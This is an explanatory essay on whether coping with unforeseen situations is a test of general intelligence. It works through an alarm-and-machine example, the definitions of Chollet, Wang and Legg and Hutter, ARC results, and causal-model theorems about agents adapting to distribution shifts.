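# Adapting to unforeseen situations as a test of general intelligence, and whether AI agents can notice relevant changes unaided

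## What adapting to an unforeseen change involves

Developers prepare an artificial intelligence (AI) system for a certain range of conditions, either by training it on examples or by writing rules for it. Eventually the system meets conditions outside that range, such as a closed road or an update to software it relies on. Many definitions of general intelligence require a system to cope with situations its creators did not foresee. To do so, it has to notice that something relevant has changed and then adjust. A system may be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other, and people may do either for it, so the claim that a system "adapted" does not establish which tasks it did itself or how well it did them.

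In this literature, an agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot or a language model that operates a computer. An unforeseen situation is one that neither the agent's training nor its developers provided for. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) points out that novelty is relative to the agent, because it depends on what the agent has met before and what it can work out from what it already knows. The same change may therefore surprise the developers but be routine for the agent, or the reverse.

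### From noticing to updating

In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) imagines an unmanned underwater vehicle, built for shallow coastal water, that enters a region with unfamiliar kelp and strong currents. Suppose the vehicle keeps veering to the right. Its control program can notice this only if it has some expectation of where the vehicle should be heading, because noticing a change means detecting that observations no longer match expectations. The agent that Muhammad and colleagues built does this by predicting the state that each action should produce and comparing the prediction with its sensor readings.

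Diagnosing means working out what has changed. If the vehicle drifts to the right, the cause could be a cross current or a misaligned propeller. Updating means revising beliefs, plan or policy to suit the change. The right revision depends on the diagnosis, because a controller that allows for currents will not fix a misaligned propeller. Technical papers usually call noticing "detection", diagnosing "characterization" and updating "accommodation".

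Langley considers only changes that already degrade performance, so the question of relevance hardly comes up for his vehicle, though it does in most settings. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, describe a robot that greets hotel guests and sees a figure it does not recognise. If the figure is a person with luggage, the robot should ask for a name and learn the face. If it is a person without luggage, who is probably not a guest, the robot should do nothing. If it is an animal, the robot should alert the staff. Judging relevance means deciding whether a difference matters to the goal, and the correct response to many differences is to do nothing. The steps also do not always come in a fixed order, because the robot here has to form some idea of what the figure is before it can tell whether the figure matters.

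*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, defines relevance more precisely by comparing the plans an agent can form with and without knowledge of the change. It calls a novelty prohibitive if no plan succeeds until the agent accounts for it, and beneficial if knowing about it allows a shorter plan. A nuisance novelty neither blocks the task nor helps with it. These labels depend on the agent and the task, so the same change can be prohibitive for one agent and a nuisance for another.

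### A machine and its alarm

Diagnosis would matter less if each symptom had one remedy. A small example with numbers shows what goes wrong when it has two.

An agent monitors a machine that has a fault in 10% of working periods. The agent cannot see a fault directly and relies on an alarm, which sounds in 90% of periods with a fault and 20% of periods without one. In each period the agent either stops the machine and loses 1 point, or lets it run and loses 4 points if it has a fault and none if it doesn't.

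Out of 100 periods, 10 have a fault, and the alarm sounds in 9 of those. It also sounds in 18 of the 90 fault-free periods. The alarm therefore sounds in 27 periods, 9 of which have a fault, so the probability of a fault when it sounds is 1/3. Letting the machine run after an alarm costs 4 × 1/3, or about 1.33, on average, while stopping it costs 1, so the agent should stop it. The two options break even when the probability of a fault is 1/4. When the alarm is silent, the probability of a fault is only about 1.4%, so the agent should let the machine run. "Stop when the alarm sounds, otherwise run" is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to turn observations into actions.

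Later the alarm starts sounding in 54% of periods, twice as often as before. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it now faces. Any agent that counts the alarms will notice the change, which is clearly relevant to the goal. Two explanations fit the new rate exactly. Someone may have installed a more sensitive sensor, which raises false alarms from 20% to 50% of fault-free periods. Or the machine may have worn out, so that faults now occur in about 48.6% of periods while the sensor works as before.

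| | Before | New sensor | More faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods with a fault | 10% | 10% | 48.6% |
| False alarms in fault-free periods | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Periods with an alarm | 27% | 54% | 54% |
| Probability that an alarm means a fault | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.81 |
| Average cost of running on through an alarm | 1.33 | 0.67 | 3.24 |
| Better action when the alarm sounds | stop | run on | stop |

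If the change the agent noticed comes from a new sensor, the agent should trust the alarm less than before and keep running when it sounds. If the same change comes from more faults, the agent should trust the alarm more and keep stopping, so only the first diagnosis gives it a reason to change its policy.

Wrongly ignoring the alarm is worse than wrongly stopping for it. Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy would. If the sensor is new and the agent keeps stopping at every alarm, its regret is 0.18 per period. If faults have multiplied and the agent has decided to ignore the alarm, its regret is about 1.21 per period, nearly seven times as much.

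An increase in faults with an unchanged sensor is called a label shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a disease that becomes more common while the symptoms it causes stay the same. A change caused by a new sensor is called a conditional shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives the example of scanners that make the same kind of tumour look different. Adjusting the assumed frequency of each condition is usually enough to correct for a label shift, but after a conditional shift, purely statistical matching of old data to new may fail.

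The agent cannot work out which diagnosis is right by counting more alarms, because both predict 54%. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, make the general point with a fair coin that someone alters so that it lands heads three times in four. The alteration might keep every head and turn half of the tails into heads, or it might turn half of the heads into tails and every tail into a head. Both give the same results, so observing the coin before and after does not reveal which alteration was made.

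The agent needs a different kind of evidence. It could read the maintenance log. If faults show up once the machine has run, it could also check the silent periods. About 2.2% of these contain a fault if the sensor is new, and about 10.6% if faults have multiplied. Or it could keep the machine running through a few alarms and see what happens, risking a loss of 4 each time.

Research on how people and animals learn raises a similar problem. A surprising reward may mean that the true value of an action has changed, or it may be noise. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, start from a standard formula in which a learner corrects its estimate by the fraction (w + v) / (w + v + s) of each surprise. Here w is the learner's current uncertainty, v is how fast the true value changes, and s is the amount of noise. Faster change calls for a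 larger correction and more noise calls for a smaller one, but both make outcomes more erratic. They can be told apart because faster change makes consecutive outcomes more correlated, while noise makes them less so. In this model, a learner that cannot detect noise mistakes it for change and therefore corrects its estimate too much.

### Being told and finding out

A shift is known if the agent is told about it and unknown if the agent must discover it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about the weather from a written report. When the agent is told that something has altered the wind measurement, it stops repeating the report's "no wind" and answers from the general likelihood of wind or from the other measurements. This is the new-sensor case, except that the agent does not have to notice or diagnose the change. The paper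 models the agent as an idealised function that takes a description of the shift and returns a policy. A well-known theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) also concerns adaptation to known shifts, where adapting means finding a policy whose regret stays below a set bound.

Ceriscioli and Mohan show that when a shift is known, the agent can put the new probabilities into its model and plan as before. When the shift is unknown, the agent has to track its uncertainty about both the current state of the world and which shift has occurred. In the alarm example, an agent that thinks a new sensor and more faults are equally likely should stop when the alarm sounds, because the probability of a fault is then about 0.49. It would have to be about 87% sure of the new sensor before continuing to run became the better choice. An agent may therefore suspect the right cause, even strongly,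 and still be right to keep its policy unchanged.

### Where the steps come apart

An agent can update without diagnosing anything. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has no concept of a ferry but must take one across a river because the bridge is closed. If a detour leads straight onto the ferry, the car can follow the road and get across without registering anything unusual. If there is only a sign suggesting the ferry, the car has to detect the problem and probably has to work out what a ferry is for. Someone who saw only the car's arrival could not tell which of these had happened. An agent can also update without a diagnosis through trial and error. If it tried running on through alarms, found this cheaper and kept doing it, it would settle on the right policy for the new sensor without knowing anything about sensors.

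The opposite failure is to diagnose a change without updating. An operator may know that the sensor is faulty while the control program still stops the machine at every alarm. Language models show a version of this. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) altered the computers that agents were working on and had another model label how far each agent got in dealing with the alteration. Grok-4.20 reached a diagnosis in 55.3% of runs and revised its strategy in 47.1%, so in at least 8% of runs it reached a diagnosis without revising its strategy. The exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because a model assigned the labels.

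An agent can also receive information and not act on it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed a file with the complete solution in the agents' working directory. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, the file appeared in the text the agents received in 79–81% of runs, but the agents opened or ran it in only 37–50% of runs. It is hard to say which step failed. The agents may not have registered the file as unexpected, or they may have avoided it because using it looked like cheating.

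One way to separate identifying a change from acting on it is to tell the agent what changed. Singh and colleagues ran their altered tasks a second time with the alteration stated in the instructions. Any improvement suggests that the agent had trouble identifying the change, and the remaining failures suggest trouble acting on it. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) instead scores separately whether the agent can name what changed in a hidden rule and how well it chooses.

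### Who does the work

For AI agents, it also matters where an update takes place. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. In ordinary use these weights are frozen, or no longer change, and Liu and colleagues observe that a deployed model normally learns nothing more until engineers decide to retrain it. A frozen model can still change its behaviour in response to text in its input, which is called in-context adaptation. For example, it may try another command after reading an error message.

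That text reaches the model through a harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that usage varies and that some authors reserve "scaffold" for the parts developers assemble in advance. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's jobs include choosing what the model sees, when to check its work and how to recover from a failure. These jobs overlap with adaptation. If the harness checks a result and reports that it is wrong, its developers have done some of the noticing for the model.

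People can also build an agent to detect changes itself. The agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) stops learning once its training is complete and starts again when its novelty detector fires. One way this happens is that the same rule of its world model fails a set number of times in a row, which the researchers set to two in their experiments. The agent did notice changes by itself, but people had decided what would count as a change.

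For any case of apparent adaptation, we can ask who or what noticed the change, who diagnosed it, who updated, and what humans supplied beforehand. In the alarm example, the agent can notice the change by counting, and with the right evidence it can choose between the diagnoses. Whoever wrote the example supplied the costs, the probabilities and the list of two possible causes. When a change is on such a list, only its timing is unforeseen. Suppose instead that damp in the wiring sets the alarm off at random in 54% of periods, whether or not the machine has a fault. An alarm is then no evidence of a fault, so the probability of one stays at 10%, and an agent that can choose only between the two listed causes will settle on a wrong one.

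## The argument that general intelligence requires coping with the unforeseen

The idea that unfamiliar situations reveal intelligence is older than computing. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, described part of intelligence as "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances", and later psychologists wrote of meeting new situations and solving new problems. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compared definitions of this kind and concluded that intelligence is an ability to deal with possibilities "which cannot be wholly anticipated". When a machine copes with a new situation, however, its designer may have anticipated that situation.

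Set out as premises, the argument about machines runs as follows:

1. In an open environment, situations arise that no designer can list in advance.
2. When a system does well in situations that its designers did list, the ability on display may be theirs.
3. A system's own generality therefore has to show in situations that its designers did not foresee.

### From listed situations to general ability

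The argument applies only to environments where the possible situations cannot all be listed in advance. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to list, so a program that checks every line of play will never meet a position its programmer did not provide for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet says that such a program does not generalize at all, because nothing about the game is uncertain to it. Streets and kitchens are too varied to list. Chollet cites work in which 30 million training situations were too few for a neural network to learn to drive from examples alone. That result shows that listing is impractical rather than impossible, and it concerns the methods of the time, but it seems safe to say that nobody can list everything that might happen on a road.

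The claim that a machine's skill may belong to its designer rests on a difference between people and machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can infer that they can learn other things too. This inference fails for Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to Chollet, neither the program nor what its makers had learned carried over to anything except similar board games. Intelligence tests have the same problem. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in such tests, but its author had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles himself and written the solution into the program.

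A system's responses can come from training data as well as from its designer. Chollet imagines a table that lists situations with a suitable action for each and handles any new situation like the most similar one listed. With unlimited examples, this table could master any video game without getting any better at generalizing. He puts OpenAI Five in this category, a system that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, ordinary players needed only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

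Strictly, this argument is only about evidence. If good performance in listed situations has two possible explanations, observers have to look at unlisted situations to tell which is right. It doesn't follow that a system with only listed skills lacks general intelligence, or that general intelligence consists in coping with the unforeseen. Those conclusions require the further premise that intelligence is the process that produces skills, not the skills themselves. Pei Wang and Chollet both hold this view, though they develop it differently.

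### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang defends a definition he first gave in 1995, by which a system is intelligent to the extent that it can "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Its knowledge is insufficient when it has no existing procedure that solves its problem, and its resources are insufficient when it has one but lacks the time or memory to run it.

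Such a system is finite, so it must manage its processing power and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may come too late to be useful. It is also open, meaning that nobody has restricted what it may experience or what others may ask of it. Wang considers a fixed ability, called instinct in animals and computation in computers, to be the opposite of intelligence, even if it can solve many problems.

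He claims that intelligence has the advantage only in environments that change, but not too fast or too radically. In a static environment a fixed procedure is usually simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one nothing works.

Under Wang's definition, a system adapts when it adjusts in light of its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes matters worse. The alarm agent that cannot tell a new sensor from more faults, and so keeps stopping the machine, will lose points if the sensor turns out to be new. It has still adapted in Wang's sense, because it revised its beliefs to fit the evidence it had. A test that counted only the lost points would not show this. "Coping" normally implies some success, so Wang's definition supports a weaker criterion, which requires a system to respond sensibly to the unforeseen but not to succeed.

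### New to the system or new to its developers

Chollet starts by distinguishing two senses in which a situation can be new. A system shows system-centric generalization when it handles situations it has not itself encountered. An image classifier does this whenever it correctly labels a photograph that was not in its training set, even if its engineers anticipated such photographs and built in rules for them. Developer-aware generalization requires the situation to be new to the developers as well, which amounts to counting them as part of the system.

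He also distinguishes degrees of generalization:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only what is already certain | Tic-tac-toe by exhaustive search |
| Local ("robustness") | New cases from a known distribution | Telling cats from dogs in new pictures |
| Broad ("flexibility") | A wide category of tasks, including situations its creators could not have foreseen, with no further human help | Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
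| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans |

Local generalization means adapting to "known unknowns", and the broader kinds mean adapting to "unknown unknowns". In the alarm example, an agent choosing between a new sensor and more faults faces a known unknown, because its designer listed both. Damp in the wiring is an unknown unknown, because the designer didn't list it.

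For Chollet, a system's intelligence is the efficiency with which it acquires skill. Leaving aside the averaging over different courses of practice, each task that the system learns to a sufficient level contributes

value of the task × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in some chosen scope. The last three terms are all shares of the information in the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the share that practice supplies, counting only what is relevant and new to the system. Generalization difficulty is the share still missing for someone who has both the initial system and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice.

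Suppose the shortest adequate program is 1,000 bits long and three systems reach the same skill. With invented and simplified figures, the fraction in the formula comes out like this:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 100 bits | 700 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Experience | 400 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |
| Generalization difficulty | 500 bits | 200 bits | 0 bits |
| Difficulty / (priors + experience) | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |

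An ordinary benchmark would rank the three systems equally. This formula gives system C a score of zero because its developers supplied the whole solution and left it nothing to generalize to. The formula lowers a system's score for skill that belongs to its designer.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper, expresses doubt that generalization can be measured and suggests that maximizing it would lead only to something trivial. Chollet's formula does define the quantity, so the objection is stronger in practice than in principle. No general method exists for finding the length of the shortest program for a task. Chollet also calls it impractical to quantify a system's prior knowledge fully, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge.

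His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), follows that advice. In each puzzle, the solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that infants are thought to have, such as a grasp of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Part of the test set is secret so that developers cannot prepare for it.

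### Definitions that leave the designer out

Other definitions do not ask who foresaw what. Legg and Hutter sum up their collection by calling intelligence "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their mathematical version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent's policy and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

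Under this formula, an agent with a ready-made policy for some environment scores at least as well there as an agent that has to learn one, and may score better because the learner can lose reward while it learns. But the sum covers infinitely many environments, and no finite list of ready-made responses would suit them all. An agent can score well overall only by working out which environment it is in, so the measure indirectly requires adaptation.

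Wang objects that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence puts no limit on computing power. An agent that examined every possibility and chose the best would count as supremely intelligent, but people do not usually regard exhaustive search as an intelligent way to solve a problem, and intelligence tests have time limits. Legg and Hutter consider limits on computing power superfluous or wrong in a definition. The disagreement matters here because an agent with unlimited computing power could consider every computable environment in advance. It might be uncertain which one it was in, but it would never meet one it had not considered. An agent with limited time will always leave some possibilities unconsidered.

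Other definitions are based on breadth of competence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and scores systems in ten areas of cognition, including reasoning about novel problems.

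Wang objects that competence definitions don't explain why some problems require intelligence and others do not. If the problems that require it are those only people can solve, a problem drops off the list as soon as a machine solves it. Still, for many purposes we want to know about competence, and Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the task as specified is the whole aim. How much the two approaches differ depends on how the tester checks competence. A fixed set of questions may include nothing that the developers failed to foresee, but a job held for several years almost certainly would include something they had not foreseen, so a system could not pass Nilsson's test over that period without some ability to handle the unforeseen.

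### If training covers almost everything

Chollet wrote before today's very large language models existed. One could now reply that models trained at this scale will meet little that is new to them, so a test of the unforeseen covers situations that rarely arise.

ARC results can support either side. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that systems stayed below 20% on the original puzzles until 2024, while the best exceeded 96% by February 2026. The gains may have come from systems handling new puzzles better or from developers anticipating them better. Chollet had asked that a benchmark avoid tasks for which developers can generate new examples, but the winners of a 2025 contest on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, used hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24%. The puzzles in the secret set were new to them, but the type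 of puzzle was familiar, so a test of broad generalization arguably became closer to a test of local generalization.

Some of the progress came from a different approach. Vahdati and colleagues also describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers that solved 20–34% of the original puzzles by training on each one as it came. *PotARCin* (2026) raises a separate question about whether a system that solves one of the original puzzles has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related applications, or has merely produced the right grid.

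Large training sets also complicate the idea of foresight. Developers who train a model on more text than anyone could read do not know everything in that text. A user may therefore present a situation that no developer thought of but that some document in the training data describes in detail. On the definition used here, the situation is not unforeseen, because the training provided for it, and success in it would not show that the model can adapt. Outsiders cannot easily rule out that such a document exists.

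The objection is right that broad training makes unforeseen situations rarer, but how rare depends on the environment. Training can only draw on what has been recorded by the time it takes place, so in a changing world unforeseen situations will become more common as time passes after training.

### People fail too

People do badly in many unfamiliar situations, and a criterion that nobody satisfies would be useless. On ARC, for example, an average worker recruited online solves 77% of the public evaluation puzzles in the original version, according to Vahdati and colleagues. On ARC-AGI-2, the average individual scored 60% in tests with over 400 people. The commonly cited human score of 100% is for the combined efforts of expert panels.

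People fail more severely on tasks other than puzzles made for people. They come close to the best answer when asked for the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but Chollet reports that when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. They are also poor at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads and almost unable to work with shapes in four dimensions.

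He answers by defining intelligence relative to a scope. He argues that human abilities are like human bodies, which can climb Everest and swim the English Channel although they evolved for neither, but would not survive on most surfaces in the universe. On this view, general intelligence means coping with the kinds of unforeseen situations that people face, about as well as people do.

Limiting the criterion to a scope of tasks saves it, but if the scope is the tasks that people can do, people will look general by definition. Chollet concedes that the choice of scope is subjective. Wang wants a definition that could also apply to an extraterrestrial, which rules out a human scope. A single score for "generality" therefore means little unless we know which situations it covers. When a benchmark sets 100% as the human level, most individual people would also score below 100%.

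### What evolution could prepare for

The psychologist Kenneth Koenigshofer, in *General Intelligence* (2017), disputes the idea that human intelligence is an adaptation to novelty. Natural selection builds complex traits only in response to conditions that recur over many generations. A truly novel problem has not occurred before, so he argues that no trait can have evolved for dealing with novel problems as such.

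One of Koenigshofer's main targets is another psychologist, Satoshi Kanazawa, who held that general intelligence evolved to solve novel problems. Kanazawa suggested that such problems may have come up often enough to drive selection, even though each one was different. Koenigshofer calls this a contradiction, since a problem cannot both recur and not recur. The charge seems too strong, because the need to solve new problems can recur even if each problem is new. But selection could have favored a general ability to solve them only if the solutions had something in common, and Koenigshofer's account of what they shared is persuasive. He says that different problems involved the same abstract relations, such as similarity, causality and the tendency of some things to vary together. In his view, evolution built in knowledge of these relations, and people use it to solve problems that their ancestors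 never met.

Koenigshofer thus accepts that people can cope with novelty, but only where a new situation has an old structure. This fits Chollet's description of extreme generalization, in which new tasks share abstract features with earlier ones. It also means that whether a situation is unforeseen depends on how it is described, as well as on who is meant to foresee it. Whoever wrote the alarm example did not foresee damp wiring. But an agent that can check whether two things vary together could discover that alarms no longer have anything to do with faults, and stop relying on them, without having any concept of damp. Its designers would have foreseen the relation but not the event, and if that disqualified the agent, it would disqualify people too.

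### No learner does well in every possible world

The no-free-lunch theorem limits how general an algorithm can be. As Chollet states it, any two optimization algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

To see why, suppose a world is a sequence of four digits, each 0 or 1, and a learner sees the first three and has to predict the fourth. Each of the eight possible openings continues with a 0 in one world and a 1 in another. So whatever the learner predicts, it will be right in exactly eight of the 16 possible worlds, whether it expects patterns to continue or to break.

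If "general" meant good at handling anything, no system could be general. But the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, and Chollet points out that the problems we actually meet are a special selection, since the universe has particular laws. He concludes from the theorem that a learner has to make assumptions to learn at all. Legg and Hutter build one into their formula by giving simple environments more weight. If Koenigshofer is right, humans get theirs from evolution.

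The theorem therefore rules out only a pure form of the criterion, in which a system copes with the unforeseen without any help from its designers. Some of the assumptions that let a system learn must come from its designers, but we can ask how specific those assumptions are. A system built to assume that causes precede effects has far more left to work out than one built to assume that every extra alarm comes from a new sensor or a worn-out machine.

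### Necessary, sufficient or a matter of degree

Success in unforeseen situations is close to necessary as evidence of general intelligence. Without it, observers who see only a system's behaviour cannot tell the system's ability from its designers'. Observers who could inspect how the system works might not need such a test.

For Wang and Chollet, the criterion is necessary by definition, because it is part of what they mean by general intelligence. Someone who defines general intelligence by competence can reject it. If developers had foreseen everything an adult might have to do and prepared a system for all of it, that system would be generally intelligent on a competence definition but would score zero on Chollet's measure. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because both sides would predict the same behaviour. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it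 is the one true definition. In an open environment, the disagreement matters less than it seems to, because nobody can build such a system.

Coping with the unforeseen is not sufficient for general intelligence. A controller that shuts down whenever a reading looks abnormal will respond safely to many events its designers never imagined, but it identifies none of them and has only one response. A single success may also be luck, as with the car that follows a detour onto a ferry without detecting anything unusual. Markets and biological evolution, two examples Chollet mentions, adapt across a wide range of conditions, but people don't usually call them intelligent. Chollet thinks this is because they are not sufficiently like humans. If so, the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" includes more than adaptation.

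All three formal approaches treat intelligence as a matter of degree. Systems can differ in how many kinds of unforeseen situation they handle, how much practice they need, and how long they take. Legg and Hutter regard time as central. They note that a system that solves a difficult problem at once may only be drawing on experience, while one that solves it eventually may only have tried a vast number of solutions. In their view, intelligence lies in learning as quickly as the problem allows.

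### When developers do the retraining

Many AI systems adapt only when their developers retrain them. Suppose the developers of the alarm agent see its costs rising, trace the problem to damp wiring, and train the agent on records from the affected periods. The retrained agent correctly ignores the alarm, but people noticed the change, diagnosed it and chose the training examples. The agent on its own does not meet the criterion, because flexibility in Chollet's sense requires a system to manage "without further human intervention".

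His theory also separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. A trained network in use is a skill program, and the procedure that trained it is the intelligent system. When retraining succeeds, the training procedure has therefore shown some intelligence. But the examples it needed count as experience, anything the developers write in by hand counts as priors, and both lower its score.

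Wang is stricter, reserving intelligence for adaptation that occurs within a single system's lifetime and depends on that system's own experience. He contrasts this with evolution, in which a species can change without its individual members changing. A series of frozen models, each replacing the last, looks rather like a species in this respect. The comparison is imperfect because retraining uses experience, whereas mutations arise regardless of it.

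People also learn from teachers without being thought less intelligent, but a pupil can usually tell that something is wrong before the teacher says so. A model that depends on its developers for retraining may have no way to act on a sign that something is wrong, even if it receives one.

If retraining runs automatically on the agent's own records, and nobody chooses when it happens or which examples it uses, then the agent and its training procedure form one system that updates itself. That system can meet the criterion even though the frozen network inside it cannot. It may still adapt slowly, so if the wiring dries out before the next round of training, the agent will learn to ignore an alarm that works again.

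## Causal theory: adapting to a change one has been told about

To update well, an agent needs some knowledge of how its world works. Several researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, have used models of cause and effect to establish how much knowledge it needs. Their best-known theorem is about an agent that is told what has changed, so it covers updating but not noticing or diagnosing the change.

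### A thermostat and its designers

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock blocking a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

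Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, gets there 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If the cheese moves, so that it is on the left 90% of the time, the mouse should go left. If only the ice changes, so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, it should also go left, because going left is now more likely to take it to the right. If both change, the effects cancel out and the mouse should go right as before. As with the car on the ferry, one could not tell from its behaviour alone whether it had noticed either change.

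The definition applies only to changes that the agent knows about. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made with the agent's knowledge before it chooses its policy from changes made afterwards without its knowledge. Only the first kind tests whether something is an agent. Without being told, the mouse could learn of a lasting change from repeated trials, but it could not adapt to a change that affects only one trial.

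A thermostat turns on a heater when a room is too cold. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. They say much the same of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy it has already produced generally won't change, because it is frozen.

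Whether a system adapts therefore depends on where we draw its boundary. If the boundary is wide enough, almost any tool is part of a system that adapts, including the rock if a plumber picked it to fit the pipe.

Even within a narrow boundary, a model with frozen weights may adapt in context. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that people can teach a language model some things through its prompt. If someone tells a model that the heater now cools, the model may reverse its commands. In that case the model itself adapts, but a person noticed and diagnosed the change.

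### Four measures of adaptation

MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how well a system adapts in four ways:

- Speed is how quickly it adapts. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur.
- Effectiveness is how well it performs with the change compared with how well it performs without it.
- Robustness is the range of changes in the environment to which it adapts appropriately.
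- Retargetability is the range of changes in its goal to which it adapts.

Comparing performance before and after a change can be misleading, because some changes make a task harder for everyone. If the ice gets more slippery, so that the mouse goes where it intends only 60% of the time, its best chance of finding the cheese falls from 70% to 58%. A mouse that still goes right performs worse than before but has zero regret, since no policy would do better. MacDermott and colleagues mention regret as a common measure of performance, and it seems the better choice here.

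Timing an agent's adaptation from when the world changes includes the time it takes to notice the change, while timing from when someone tells the agent measures only how fast it updates. MacDermott and colleagues also borrow a ranking from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which agents can adapt by evolution, experience, planning or, at the highest level, learning from others. They place language models at the highest level. But an agent that adapts only by learning from others can't adapt until someone else has noticed the change.

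### What an adaptable agent has to know

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt asked whether an agent needs to understand causes to adapt. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of shifts must have a causal model of its environment.

A causal model has two parts. One is a diagram, G, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The other is a set of probabilities, P(vᵢ | paᵢ), for the values of each variable given the values of its direct causes, or "parents". Together they can be used to predict the effects of changing a variable. For example, curing a disease removes its symptoms, but suppressing the symptoms leaves the disease in place. Someone who knew only how often the disease and its symptoms occur together could not predict either result.

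An intervention, σ, is an outside change to the way a variable gets its value. It might fix the variable at one value, add the same amount to every value, or swap "yes" and "no". Richens and Everitt use simple interventions like these, which do not depend on the values of other variables. They also use mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

The agent makes a decision and receives a utility, U, which is its score. It adapts to a shift if its policy π_σ keeps regret within a bound δ:

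E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

where E[U] is the average score and π*_σ is the best possible policy after the shift. Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions. The agent's decision must not alter anything else that affects the score, and no single policy may be best in every environment. Without the second assumption an agent would have nothing to adapt to.

They then prove three theorems, the first two of which hold for almost all environments:

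1. Given the optimal policy for every mixture of simple interventions, one can work out the whole causal model, meaning the diagram and the probabilities, for all the variables that affect the score directly or indirectly.
2. Given policies with regret of at most δ, one can work out an approximate model P′ in which |P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ). The error γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.
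3. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out the best policy for any intervention and for any score that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error.

"Almost all" excludes environments with an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of the scores but never their average. The optimal policy would not change with that variable, so no one could detect it from the agent's decisions.

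The word "learn" in the title is stronger than the proof supports. The theorems establish that a robust agent's policy contains the information in a causal model, in whatever form and from whatever source. Engineers could have written the model in by hand. Chollet's imaginary table of situations and responses would also contain this information if it had an entry for every shift. We therefore cannot determine from the theorems whether the agent or its designers figured out how the world works.

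### How decisions reveal a causal model

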